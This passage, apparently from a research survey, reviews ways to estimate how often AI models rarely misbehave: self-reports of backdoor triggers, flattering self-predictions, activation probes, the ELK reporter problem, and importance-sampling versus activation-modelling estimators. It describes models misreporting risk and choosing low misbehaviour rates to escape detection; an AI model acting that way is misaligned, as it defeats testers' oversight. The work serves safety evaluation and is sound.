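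Models have less access to their tendencies that appear only under rare conditions. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tested models with five kinds of implanted backdoor. Before special training, the models scored at most 0.008 out of 1 at naming their own triggers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded them for proposing triggers that worked, they scored between 0.54 and 1. Another method, called Introspection Adapters, trains one add-on across many models with known hidden behaviours, then attaches it to a new model so that the model describes its own. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tried this on eight fine-tuned versions of an open model, with rates of successful reports ranging from 0 to 1.

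A correct description of when a model misbehaves would be very useful even without a probability. If a model reports that it sabotages code whenever a certain phrase appears, a tester can estimate the rate of sabotage from how often users write that phrase.

The broadest test of self-predicted rates is more recent, and its results were mostly negative. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often 12 models misbehaved or made mistakes in nine evaluations, under many conditions, and asked the models to predict those rates. For example, one evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each school or university subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject.

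The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions were useless for telling conditions apart.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, given the same record | 0.28 |
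| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The comparisons between rows are more informative than the low numbers. A model's answers predicted its own behaviour no better when the question was about itself than when it was about AI agents in general, and other models' predictions about themselves matched its behaviour even more closely. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's self-description is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions added a little information beyond what other models' behaviour could predict, although this need not be self-knowledge. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting themselves.

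The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In an evaluation of misuse under pressure, their self-predictions were on average 42 points below the measured rates, so a safety test that relied on them would underestimate the risk.

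Fine-tuning the model on a record of its behaviour helped, but it also changed that behaviour, so the model partly learned to describe what it used to do. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for these difficulties: a network processing one prompt may represent what it is about to do, but its rate of misbehaviour across many prompts is a property of the weights as a whole, which it doesn't need to represent while processing any one prompt. Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict what they would do on a single prompt, which may be why they got better results.

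None of these experiments appears to have tested rates below 1 percent. Blandfort and Pawar used between 8 and 60 runs per condition where they report the number, so the lowest nonzero rate they could observe was about 1.7 percent. In their test of blackmail and similar actions, five of the 12 model configurations never misbehaved in 480 runs. The researchers excluded those five because there was no misbehaviour to correlate with the predictions, although the true average rate could still have been as high as 0.6 percent.

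There are also signs that a frontier model's answers to questions may not match what it does during a task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute and found that several models often took actions that they said, when asked separately, would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question.

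### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. It can work even if the model doesn't answer honestly or can't put what it represents into words.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. The researchers split the reasoning at these points, recorded the activations at the end of each piece, and had another model label the answers right or wrong. The best probe, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one more than 90 percent of the time. On new questions from the same source as the training data, the calibration error was mostly below 0.1 and at most 0.14.

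The probes could partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy was 79 percent at best, and only about 14 points lower when it read the activations a tenth of the way through the reasoning.

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes probes that predict a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question. The best combined activations from all the text so far and were right 88 percent of the time on a general-knowledge benchmark, averaged over every position in the reasoning. Probes that used one token at a time were right at most 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On easy questions, probes could often predict the answer from the start, while the model went on discussing the alternatives. On difficult science questions, they became accurate only gradually, roughly in step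 with the written reasoning.

These results weaken Podolak and Verma's claim that there is nothing inside the model to read. But Zhang and colleagues found that probes worked much worse on a similar model that had not learned to reason at length. So the reasoning may create the information the probe reads, at least when the question is hard. Until a model has worked out whether it will misbehave, its activations may contain no prediction.

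### Why common events do not calibrate rare ones

A well-calibrated probe could be a very efficient estimator. Suppose it reads the activations early in a run and gives the probability that the run will end in sabotage. By averaging this probability over 10,000 ordinary runs, a tester could estimate the rate of sabotage even if it occurs in only one run in a million and none of the 10,000 runs ended that way.

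However, a tiny error in the probe's scores would make the estimate badly wrong. If the probe gave every harmless run a score of 0.1 percent, the estimate would be 1,000 times too high. Yet the calibration error would be only about 0.001, far better than any result above, and a probe that always gave zero would have an even lower one.

Training such a probe also requires examples. With a million ordinary runs and one case of sabotage, the probe would have almost nothing to learn from, so a developer would probably add examples from an altered model or give the rare cases more weight. Zhang and colleagues used weights to correct an imbalance in the other direction, because most of their models' answers were right. Weighting changes what the score means. If each case of the behaviour counts c times as much as a harmless one, a perfectly trained probe gives a score s with

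s / (1 − s) = c · p / (1 − p),

where p is the true probability. With c equal to a million, a score of 99 percent means a probability of about one in 10,000.

The tester can reverse this calculation, but the result is very sensitive to the score. A score of 99.9 percent would mean about one in 1,000, so a difference that hardly matters for a classifier changes the estimate tenfold. The calculation also assumes that the added examples resemble the sabotage the original model would commit, so it has the same coverage problem as importance sampling.

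Zhang and colleagues found that a probe's calibration can fail on a new kind of input. When they trained probes on three other sets of problems and tested them on AIME, the calibration error rose from 0.10 to between 0.25 and 0.31. The probe trained on logic puzzles had the worst calibration of the three, even though it ranked the AIME answers as well as a probe trained on AIME itself. A probe can therefore still pick out the riskier cases well when its probabilities are no longer reliable.

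In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of having few or no bad cases in the training data. They tried to distinguish safe from malicious sequences of computer commands using methods that learn without correct labels. The methods did poorly even when the training data contained equal numbers of each, partly because they picked up on irrelevant features such as length. They often did worse when 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe.

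### Reporting what people would believe

A model trained to answer questions about what it knows may learn to report something else, even if the developer has enough examples. This is the main difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge, an earlier research problem of the Alignment Research Center. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the problem using the Center's example of a diamond in a vault.

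An AI system guards a diamond by operating traps and sensors too complicated for people to follow. The people check its work through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the people will think the diamond is safe, though the system may represent internally that it is gone. The developers therefore add a "reporter", a second output connected to the same network, and train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

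Two different reporters would do well in this training. One is a direct translator, which finds what the network represents about the diamond and puts it into words. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that answer. As long as the training labels are correct, the two give identical answers, so the training cannot distinguish them. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets the better score.

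One proposal is to prefer the simpler reporter, since predicting a person's beliefs seems harder than looking up a fact the network has already computed. The Center objects that a network might represent the vault atom by atom, in which case translating its state into a statement about a diamond could be more complicated than imitating a person. Another proposal is to have a skilled operator stage thefts that fool everyone else, and label those examples correctly. But a reporter could then simulate the operator, and would fail on any trick the operator could not think of.

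The same problem applies to probabilities. Developers could train a reporter to state how likely a behaviour is, using behaviours common enough to measure. For these behaviours, the model's own credence may be practically the same as a competent tester's estimate. But the tester would estimate a probability close to zero for a betrayal that no tester has ever seen, and a human simulator would report that estimate even if the model expected to betray its users next year.

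Methods that learn without human labels are meant to avoid this. One looks for a pattern in the activations that gives opposite and confident values when the same statement is marked true and when it is marked false. Truth has this property, but so do other things. When Canavan and colleagues applied such methods to political claims, most separated the claims by political leaning, although the prompt asked about truth. When the data mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, the methods' outputs were often at least as confident for the value judgements as for the mathematics. No method they tested was reliable against all the problems they studied. They warn that such a failure could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to compare with.

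### A planner's credence

No experiment seems to have measured how likely a model thinks it is to get an opportunity to misbehave. The closest evidence is about how models judge unlikely events in general. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that several small models from around 2024 sometimes gave impossible sentences a higher probability than unlikely ones. For example, the models gave a higher probability to a sentence in which a car gets a parking ticket from a brake than to one in which it gets the ticket from an explorer. The probability of a sentence is not quite a belief about the world, and current models are much more capable, but the result suggests caution in trusting how a model ranks very small probabilities.

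Elicitation would be easiest if a model chose its own rate of misbehaviour, because there would then be a definite number to elicit. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* reports that frontier models can act at very low specified rates when instructed to. A model that chose a low rate to escape detection would have reason to give a different number when asked, so a tester would need to read the number from its reasoning or activations.

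## Searching for inputs against modelling activations: tests on small networks

Wu and Hilton compared two ways of estimating how often a language model produces a rare output: searching for inputs that cause it, and modelling the distribution of the network's activations. Search gave better estimates. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a different scoring rule in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and search came last. Both studies used the same benchmark, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a good estimate.

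### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. They estimated the probability that the model, at temperature 0, outputs one particular token next. Each of the eight input distributions draws almost every token independently of the others, so the inputs look like shuffled text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, jumbled Spanish or fragments of code.

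For each model and distribution, the experiments used 256 target tokens, chosen at random from those with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. In that many runs, naive sampling has about a 6 percent chance of producing a one-in-a-million token even once.

The search methods used more computation than this suggests. They also run the model backwards to calculate gradients. And they start again for every target token, so 256 estimates take at least 17 million runs, while the main activation method can use the same 65,000 runs for all 256 tokens.

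### Two ways to search

Both search methods are forms of importance sampling in which the proposal changes the inputs. To find helpful changes, they use the gradient of the target token's logit. This gradient roughly predicts how much the logit would rise if a different token replaced the one at a given position in the input.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the input tokens independent but makes the helpful ones more common. If pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, the new probability is

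qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

Here ∝ means the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The score sᵢ(x) is the gradient's prediction for token x at position i, averaged over inputs drawn from q, and T sets the strength of the change. With T = 1, if one token scores 3 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 20.

The scores depend on q, and q depends on the scores, so the method improves them in turn. It starts with all scores at zero, draws 256 inputs, calculates their gradients and updates a running average of the scores. It repeats this 256 times. Each batch also gives an estimate, in which every input that produces the target token counts with the weight

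p₁(x₁)/q₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂)/q₂(x₂) · …,

and the final answer is the average over all batches.

ITGIS cannot make combinations of tokens more common. Suppose the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. No single token helps much on average, so the method has little basis for favouring one token over another.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) deals with this by scoring the whole input. If M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x, the proposal is

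q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T).

MHIS reaches this distribution by repeated editing, much as Dorman and colleagues' tilted sampling does with outputs. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change according to how it affects the logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the suggestion step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding jailbreaks. After a warm-up period, every visited input that produces the target counts with the weight

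p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T),

and the estimate is the average over all visited inputs. The method estimates the constant Z from the same inputs, as 1 divided by the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T).

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method could become an estimator in this way, as long as someone can calculate the weights. But if the search never finds an input that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

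### Two ways to model the activations

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. On each random input, it measures how far the target's logit is from the highest logit, with a negative number if the target loses. It fits a bell curve to these differences and calculates how much of the curve lies above zero:

estimate = Pr[ N(μ, σ²) ≥ 0 ],

where N(μ, σ²) is a Gaussian variable with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the differences. If the target is 12 points behind on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the estimate is about 8 in 10 million. For the benchmark, Wu and Hilton replaced this with a similar formula that has four adjustable constants, which they fitted to the known probabilities.

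Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence to the network's last activations, from which it calculates the logits. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last activations v for each.
2. Rescale them as u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where μ is their mean and AAᵀ is their covariance matrix. After this step, called whitening, every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
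3. Choose a direction and split each u into a part a along it and a remainder b.
4. Combine the a from every input with the b from every input, and calculate the share of combinations that would make the model output the target.

As a formula,

estimate = (1/n²) · (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ gives the target).

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the random inputs Wu and Hilton used to measure the true probabilities. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the computer can sort the values of a and count how many fall inside that interval instead of checking every combination.

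The saving depends on the choice of direction. Suppose a and b are independent numbers that each follow a standard bell curve, and the event has a probability of one in a billion. If the event happens whenever a alone is large enough, combining the parts saves nothing, and the method needs about a billion runs. It needs about 32,000 runs if the event depends on a + b being large enough, and about 100,000 if it depends on a + 2b. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest whitened activation that gives the target, which is the most likely such activation if the activations follow a bell curve.

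Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its performance improved at first, then levelled off below that of the search methods. They conclude that the assumption of independence limits QLD, because more runs would have fixed an uneven split.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Squared error would be a poor way to score these estimates. If the true probability is one in a billion and the estimate is one in a million, the estimate is a thousand times too high, but the squared error is only about 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

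p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is right, and it depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true value. It is larger for underestimates than for overestimates by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high gives 1.4. For a factor of a thousand, the losses are about 990 and 6.

The Alignment Research Center's blog post about the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, puts the estimate on top of the ratio instead of underneath. That would penalise overestimates more than underestimates. Only the paper's version makes the loss a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe.

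Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The chance that the event happens on the next run is the average of the two, about one in 2 million. This estimate also has the lowest expected loss under the paper's version of the loss. If the ratio were reversed, the best estimate would be about one in 500 million, so the forecaster would score best by nearly ignoring the more dangerous possibility.

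The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often give. Wu and Hilton therefore adjust all estimates before scoring them. An original estimate x becomes

a·xᶜ + b,

and they choose a, b and c to minimise the loss, separately for each method and input distribution. To avoid rewarding a method for memorising the answers, they score each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

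With this correction, a method scores well on the benchmark if its output helps to predict the true probability, even if the output itself is far off. If a method's estimates are always 20 times too high, for example, the fit can divide them all by 20. If they are all zero, the fit replaces them with the best single number for that set of tokens. Someone testing a real model could not make this correction, because it requires the true probabilities of similar events.

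### How the methods ranked

The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions (lower is better). The constant is the best single number for each set of tokens. It stands in for naive sampling, which would return zero for most of the tokens.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
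| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both activation methods at every size, and GLD was barely better than the constant. None of the methods was very accurate. Wu and Hilton also scored the estimates by squared error on a logarithmic scale, which is easier to interpret. By this measure, estimates for the four-layer model were typically off by a factor of about 5 for MHIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant, even after the fit.

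ITGIS got worse as the models got larger, while MHIS did not. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The clearest case is a set of prompts that list letters with matching words, such as "A for American R for Return". On these prompts, the loss of ITGIS rose from 0.80 on the one-layer model to 2.30 on the four-layer model, while the loss of MHIS fell from 1.23 to 0.55.

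The best method also varied with the type of input. These are averages over the three models:

| Inputs | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal characters | 2.40 | 2.34 | 1.66 |
| Capitalised words from Python code | 2.26 | 1.74 | 2.13 |
| Python code ending in a colon | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.37 |
| Python code starting with "if" | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| "He screamed" or "She screamed", then capitals | 2.28 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
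| English words | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Spanish words | 1.63 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Letters with matching words | 2.33 | 1.58 | 0.94 |

One or other of the two search methods had the lowest loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. QLD was slightly ahead in the remaining one, the one-layer model on Spanish words. But a tester would have to choose between the search methods without knowing which would work better, and QLD beat at least one of them in 10 of the 24.

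The original results may also slightly understate how well QLD performs. Parulekar and Liu found a bug in the published code that chooses QLD's direction, and report that QLD does better with the bug fixed. Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in that code, but did not expect them to matter.

### A score that accepts zero

Parulekar and Liu object that the fit uses information no real tester would have. Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, gives a finite score to an estimate of zero, so the estimates need no correction first. The loss is

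p^(α−2−γ) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

with the integral running from the true probability p to the estimate p̂. It adds up a cost for every probability t between the two. With α above zero, mistakes near zero cost more, and the small constant ε stops this cost from becoming infinite. The factor in front makes the same relative error cost about the same for rare and very rare events, unless the user sets γ above zero to give the rarest ones more weight.

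The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 2, without the constant ε, it is the Itakura–Saito loss with the true probability in the numerator of the ratio. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten gives a loss of about 3 whether it is too high or too low. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where an underestimate could be much more harmful than a false alarm.

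The penalty for an estimate of zero is still very large. With the paper's values of ε, it is about 330 at α = 1.5 and about 300,000 at α = 2 for a one-in-ten-million event.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose a new activation method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It applies splitting to the activations, so it does not need to find an input that produces the target.

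The method first records the last activations on 65,536 random inputs and whitens them. It assumes that each whitened coordinate follows a Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Then it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with 2,000 activations, and score each one by how far the target's logit is above the highest of the others.
2. Set a threshold that 40 percent of them pass, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
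3. Move each copy in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, where the target wins. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round.

An event with probability one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is a little under one in a billion.

Each proposed step has the form

u′ = u + h·∇log π(u) + √(2h)·ξ,

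where π is the assumed distribution of activations, h is the step size and ξ is random noise. The middle term pulls the activation back towards ordinary values, so that the method does not wander off to activations the model would hardly ever have. The rising threshold moves the whole set towards the target.

The method therefore estimates the probability of the target under π, which may differ from its probability on real inputs. For hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu tested several versions of π on 12 target tokens. Estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 11 of the tokens with a Gaussian, for one with the version used in the main experiments, and for none with an even heavier-tailed version.

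The choice of tail mattered much less for the other two distributions tested. These results are further evidence that a bell curve can give a badly wrong estimate of how often a trained network's activations take extreme values.

GA-AMLS relies on the presumption of independence too, since the main version of π treats the coordinates as independent. The 8 percent failure rate also fell to zero when Parulekar and Liu let the coordinates become extreme together. The method can count activations that no input would produce, which is one of the problems the Center identified with modelling activations in general.

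### How the penalty changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu scored all the methods again, without the fit:

| Method | Equal penalties (α = 1.5): one, two, four layers | Heavier penalty for underestimates (α = 2): one, two, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,000, 4,500 |

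With equal penalties, an activation method had the lowest loss in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, almost the opposite of Wu and Hilton's result. The search methods did badly mainly because they often found no example and returned zero.

It is debatable whether a zero should count this heavily. A search that finds nothing shows that the event is hard to find, and it would be unwise to report that the event is impossible. Wu and Hilton's fit replaces zeros with a sensible small number, but it uses the true probabilities to choose that number. Parulekar and Liu take each zero literally, and their penalty for it depends on ε. When they increased ε, the losses of the search methods fell steeply. So the first scoring method overrates search and the second underrates it. A fairer comparison might fix in advance what each method reports when it finds nothing.

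Neither activation method returns zero in that way, so the comparison between them is easier to interpret. GA-AMLS did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well on the two-layer model, when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, QLD did better at all three sizes, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, and this scoring rule penalises overestimates only lightly.

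Multiplying a more accurate estimate by a safety margin would give a tester the same protection as a tendency to overestimate. But GA-AMLS's errors differ so much between tokens that the margin is hard to choose. If an estimate is a thousand times too low, for example, a margin of ten still leaves it a hundred times too low. The standard deviation of GA-AMLS's errors was between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the setting, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD.

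Repeating the estimate would not reveal the problem. In five runs on the same token, GA-AMLS estimates typically differed by a tenth of an order of magnitude or less, even when they were far from the truth. Under-coverage in importance sampling can likewise produce estimates that are consistent but wrong.

Noise in the reference values also affects the ranking. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, GA-AMLS no longer clearly beat QLD with equal penalties. GA-AMLS's advantage was largest for rare tokens. For those that appeared 50 to 200 times, its loss was 12 to 21 in the three models, compared with 45 to 73 for QLD. For tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD did better on the two-layer and four-layer models.

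GA-AMLS beat search, but it also used far more compute. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. GA-AMLS used about 40 times as many arithmetic operations as MHIS, which would presumably return fewer zeros if it had 40 times its usual compute. Extra compute doesn't explain QLD's advantage over search, although that advantage still depends on the penalty for zeros.

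### Beating sampling on random networks

The Alignment Research Center's later experiments gave much stronger results for methods that use a network's internals, but on untrained networks. Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation, their extension of the Gaussian method, on multilayer perceptrons with random weights and Gaussian inputs. They ran each network on 17 billion random inputs to get reference values.

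At a width of 256, the best versions of the activation-modelling methods had a squared error around 1,000 times lower than random sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version, which tracks cumulants up to the fourth order, did worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on random sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

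The researchers conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the network's output, is at most

c · (L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, K is the highest order of cumulant and c depends only on K. If they are right, going from two to eight layers with K = 3 would multiply this limit by 64. Making the network four times as wide would restore it, at the price of more computing.

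The test on rare events used a threshold as the last activation function, so that the output is 1 if a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding the threshold. The networks had four hidden layers of width 256, and the estimator used K = 3. With the same amount of computing, random sampling could test 5,695 inputs, so it would rarely find an event with a probability much below one in 6,000.

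The mechanistic estimates had a relative error below 30 percent for probabilities around 2 in a million. They beat every other method tested until the probability fell to around 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times below the smallest probability that sampling could estimate. This is an advantage for estimating rare events from a model's internals, and it did not require an example of the event. However, the paper mainly compares these estimates with random sampling, which QLD also beat on trained language models, so the result does not show whether a search guided by gradients would have done as well on the same networks.

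The savings are also partly theoretical for now. Wu and colleagues count arithmetic operations, but most of their code's running time goes on a small share of them, which they have not yet made efficient. They expect more engineering to solve this.

The researchers' one experiment with training suggests learned structure makes estimation harder. They trained a small network to imitate a random one by reducing the estimated difference between the two networks' outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. The researchers suggest their estimates may become less accurate once the network's weights are no longer random.

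Some entries for deeper random networks in the Center's estimation contest still run the network on sampled inputs. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry for networks of width 1,024 and depth 16. The entry weights a form of covariance propagation at 75 percent and sampling at 25 percent, and its reported error is about 25 percent below a baseline.

*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by the entrant skibidi toilet (2026), reduces the problem for networks of width 256 and depth 32 to an average over a sphere, which it estimates from a set of chosen points. The contestants' own reports are only suggestive, but they fit the Center's finding that purely mechanistic methods perform poorly on deep networks.

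### A negative result, or an easy case for search

On a pessimistic reading, modelling activations has not yet outperformed searching for inputs in a fair comparison on trained language models. QLD used less compute than the search methods, but its performance levelled off with more. The gap also grew with model size, from a loss 0.33 above that of the better search method with one layer to 0.68 above it with four.

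The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have outperformed the two search methods it tested, ITGIS and MHIS, but its researchers did not implement them because they were more interested in activation methods. Neither Parulekar and Liu's reversal nor the Center's later successes change the comparison much, since the reversal depends on how one scores a failed search and the successes concern only random networks.

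On an optimistic reading, the benchmark is an easy case for search. The target is a single token with its own logit, so a search can always use the gradient to estimate which changes to the input would help. Because the input tokens are independent, the search can replace one without making the rest implausible, and it can calculate the weights exactly. Wu and Hilton chose such inputs partly for these reasons, and they acknowledge that the harms people worry about would involve long outputs or actions in the world. A search for a plan that leads to sabotage would have no such simple score to follow.

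QLD is also a crude example of the kind of method the Center has in mind. It learns the distribution of the last layer's activations from samples, without using any information about how the earlier layers produced them. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against methods that would analyse the whole network.

For a tester who needs an estimate today, the pessimistic reading seems right, and search is the better choice whenever it finds examples. The optimistic reading concerns cases where search finds nothing, and neither benchmark paper includes an event designed to be hard for search. A smaller version of the hash example could provide one. A small network could be built to output the target only when 30 scrambled bits of its input are all 1. The true probability would be about one in a billion, which a few billion runs could measure. A gradient search with 65,000 runs would almost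 certainly return zero, while a method that could identify the 30 bits would estimate the probability almost exactly.

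## What it means to know a probability as well as the model does

A small network that fires only when 30 scrambled bits are all 1 has a simple rule, so anyone who finds the bits can calculate the probability. If the rule is more complicated, even someone who can read every weight may be unable to calculate it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore asks that an estimate use everything the model, or the process that trained it, knows about the event, and no more. This model-relative standard doesn't require accurate estimates of every network's behaviour. The main dispute about ARC's approach is whether "knows" has a clear enough meaning here.

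### Why accuracy is too much to ask

Suppose a model's input is a list of variables, each true or false, and the model misbehaves whenever their values satisfy a certain formula. The formula is a long chain of clauses with three parts each:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and …

A clause holds if at least one of its parts is true, and a setting of the variables satisfies the formula if every clause holds. The Center's puzzle with five variables and three conditions was a formula of this kind, small enough to check all 32 settings. Each extra variable doubles the number of settings, so 100 variables have about 10³⁰.

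Deciding whether any setting satisfies such a formula is called 3-SAT. Programs can solve many formulas with hundreds of variables, but every known method takes exponentially long on the hardest ones, and most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on all of them. 3-SAT is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems that have resisted decades of work.

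Estimating the probability of satisfying the formula is at least as hard as deciding whether any setting satisfies it. A method that always came within a factor of two of the true probability would return zero exactly when no setting satisfies the formula, so it would solve 3-SAT. A neural network can compute any such formula, so a fast estimator that was accurate for every network would also solve 3-SAT.

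### Reasonable guesses about a formula

In a formula with 100 variables and 100 clauses, each clause holds with probability 7/8, as in the small puzzle. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million.

If coin flips decided whether each variable in each clause has a "not", then any given setting of the variables has a 7/8 chance of satisfying each clause, independently of the others. So (7/8)¹⁰⁰ is exactly the average probability over all the formulas the coin flips could have produced. An individual formula's probability may be far from this average, but someone who knows only that the formula was generated this way can't give a better estimate.

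Now suppose that none of the clauses contains a "not". The first estimate will then be too low, and the Center's correction for the number of true variables shows by how much. If m of the n variables are true, a clause fails only when all three of its variables are false, so it holds with probability

1 − (n − m)(n − m − 1)(n − m − 2) / [n(n − 1)(n − 2)].

(The Center's post makes an error at this step by counting the settings in which all three parts of a clause are true, although one true part is enough.) Raising the probability that a clause is true to the power of 100 for each m, then averaging over m, weighted by the number of settings with m true variables, gives about 2 in 10,000, almost 130 times the first estimate. Settings with 61 true variables contribute the most, although a typical setting has 50.

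A single lopsided variable can also change the estimate. Suppose the signs are mixed overall, but one variable appears in 20 clauses and never with a "not". When it is true, those 20 clauses hold automatically and the other 80 all hold with probability (7/8)⁸⁰, about 23 in a million. When it is false, each of the 20 clauses has only two other variables that could satisfy it, which multiplies that probability by (3/4)²⁰, about 0.003. The average of the two cases is 11.5 in a million, about seven times the first estimate.

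Combining many such corrections is harder because the variables share clauses. The Center suggests choosing the weights by linear regression, treating the formula as if it came from a group of similar formulas with random signs. This lowers the average squared error on random formulas, but it can give a negative probability. The Center concludes that we have to decide which errors matter before we can say which estimate is best.

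Each correction compares the formula with a smaller group of similar ones, which statisticians call a reference class. The estimate is reasonable if the formula is a random member of its class, but can be very wrong if somebody selected it for a property not used to define the class. For example, suppose someone picks a secret setting and keeps only clauses that hold for it. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the estimate for a random formula is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵, and at most one random formula in about 49,000 has any satisfying setting. The formula built around the secret setting has at least one, so its true probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is about 50,000 times the estimate. Anyone who knows how the formula was built can work out this lower bound without solving it.

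For random formulas, the Center can now do better than the average over a class. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a method that processes a particular formula one clause at a time. After each clause, it simplifies its description of the settings that satisfy the clauses so far, keeping the information most likely to matter for later clauses. The method can select this information because it uses the distribution the clauses are drawn from. For the same amount of computation, it is roughly as accurate as random sampling or better, up to logarithmic factors, and, as with random networks, it needs no advice. Random formulas are the easy half of the problem, though. The rigged formula is closer to a trained network, since training also selects. The Center says that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of how often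 it behaves catastrophically.

### From selection to estimation

The Center's case for the model-relative standard starts from this point about selection. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident. So if a trained model is at all likely to take one, training must have selected weights that make it likely.
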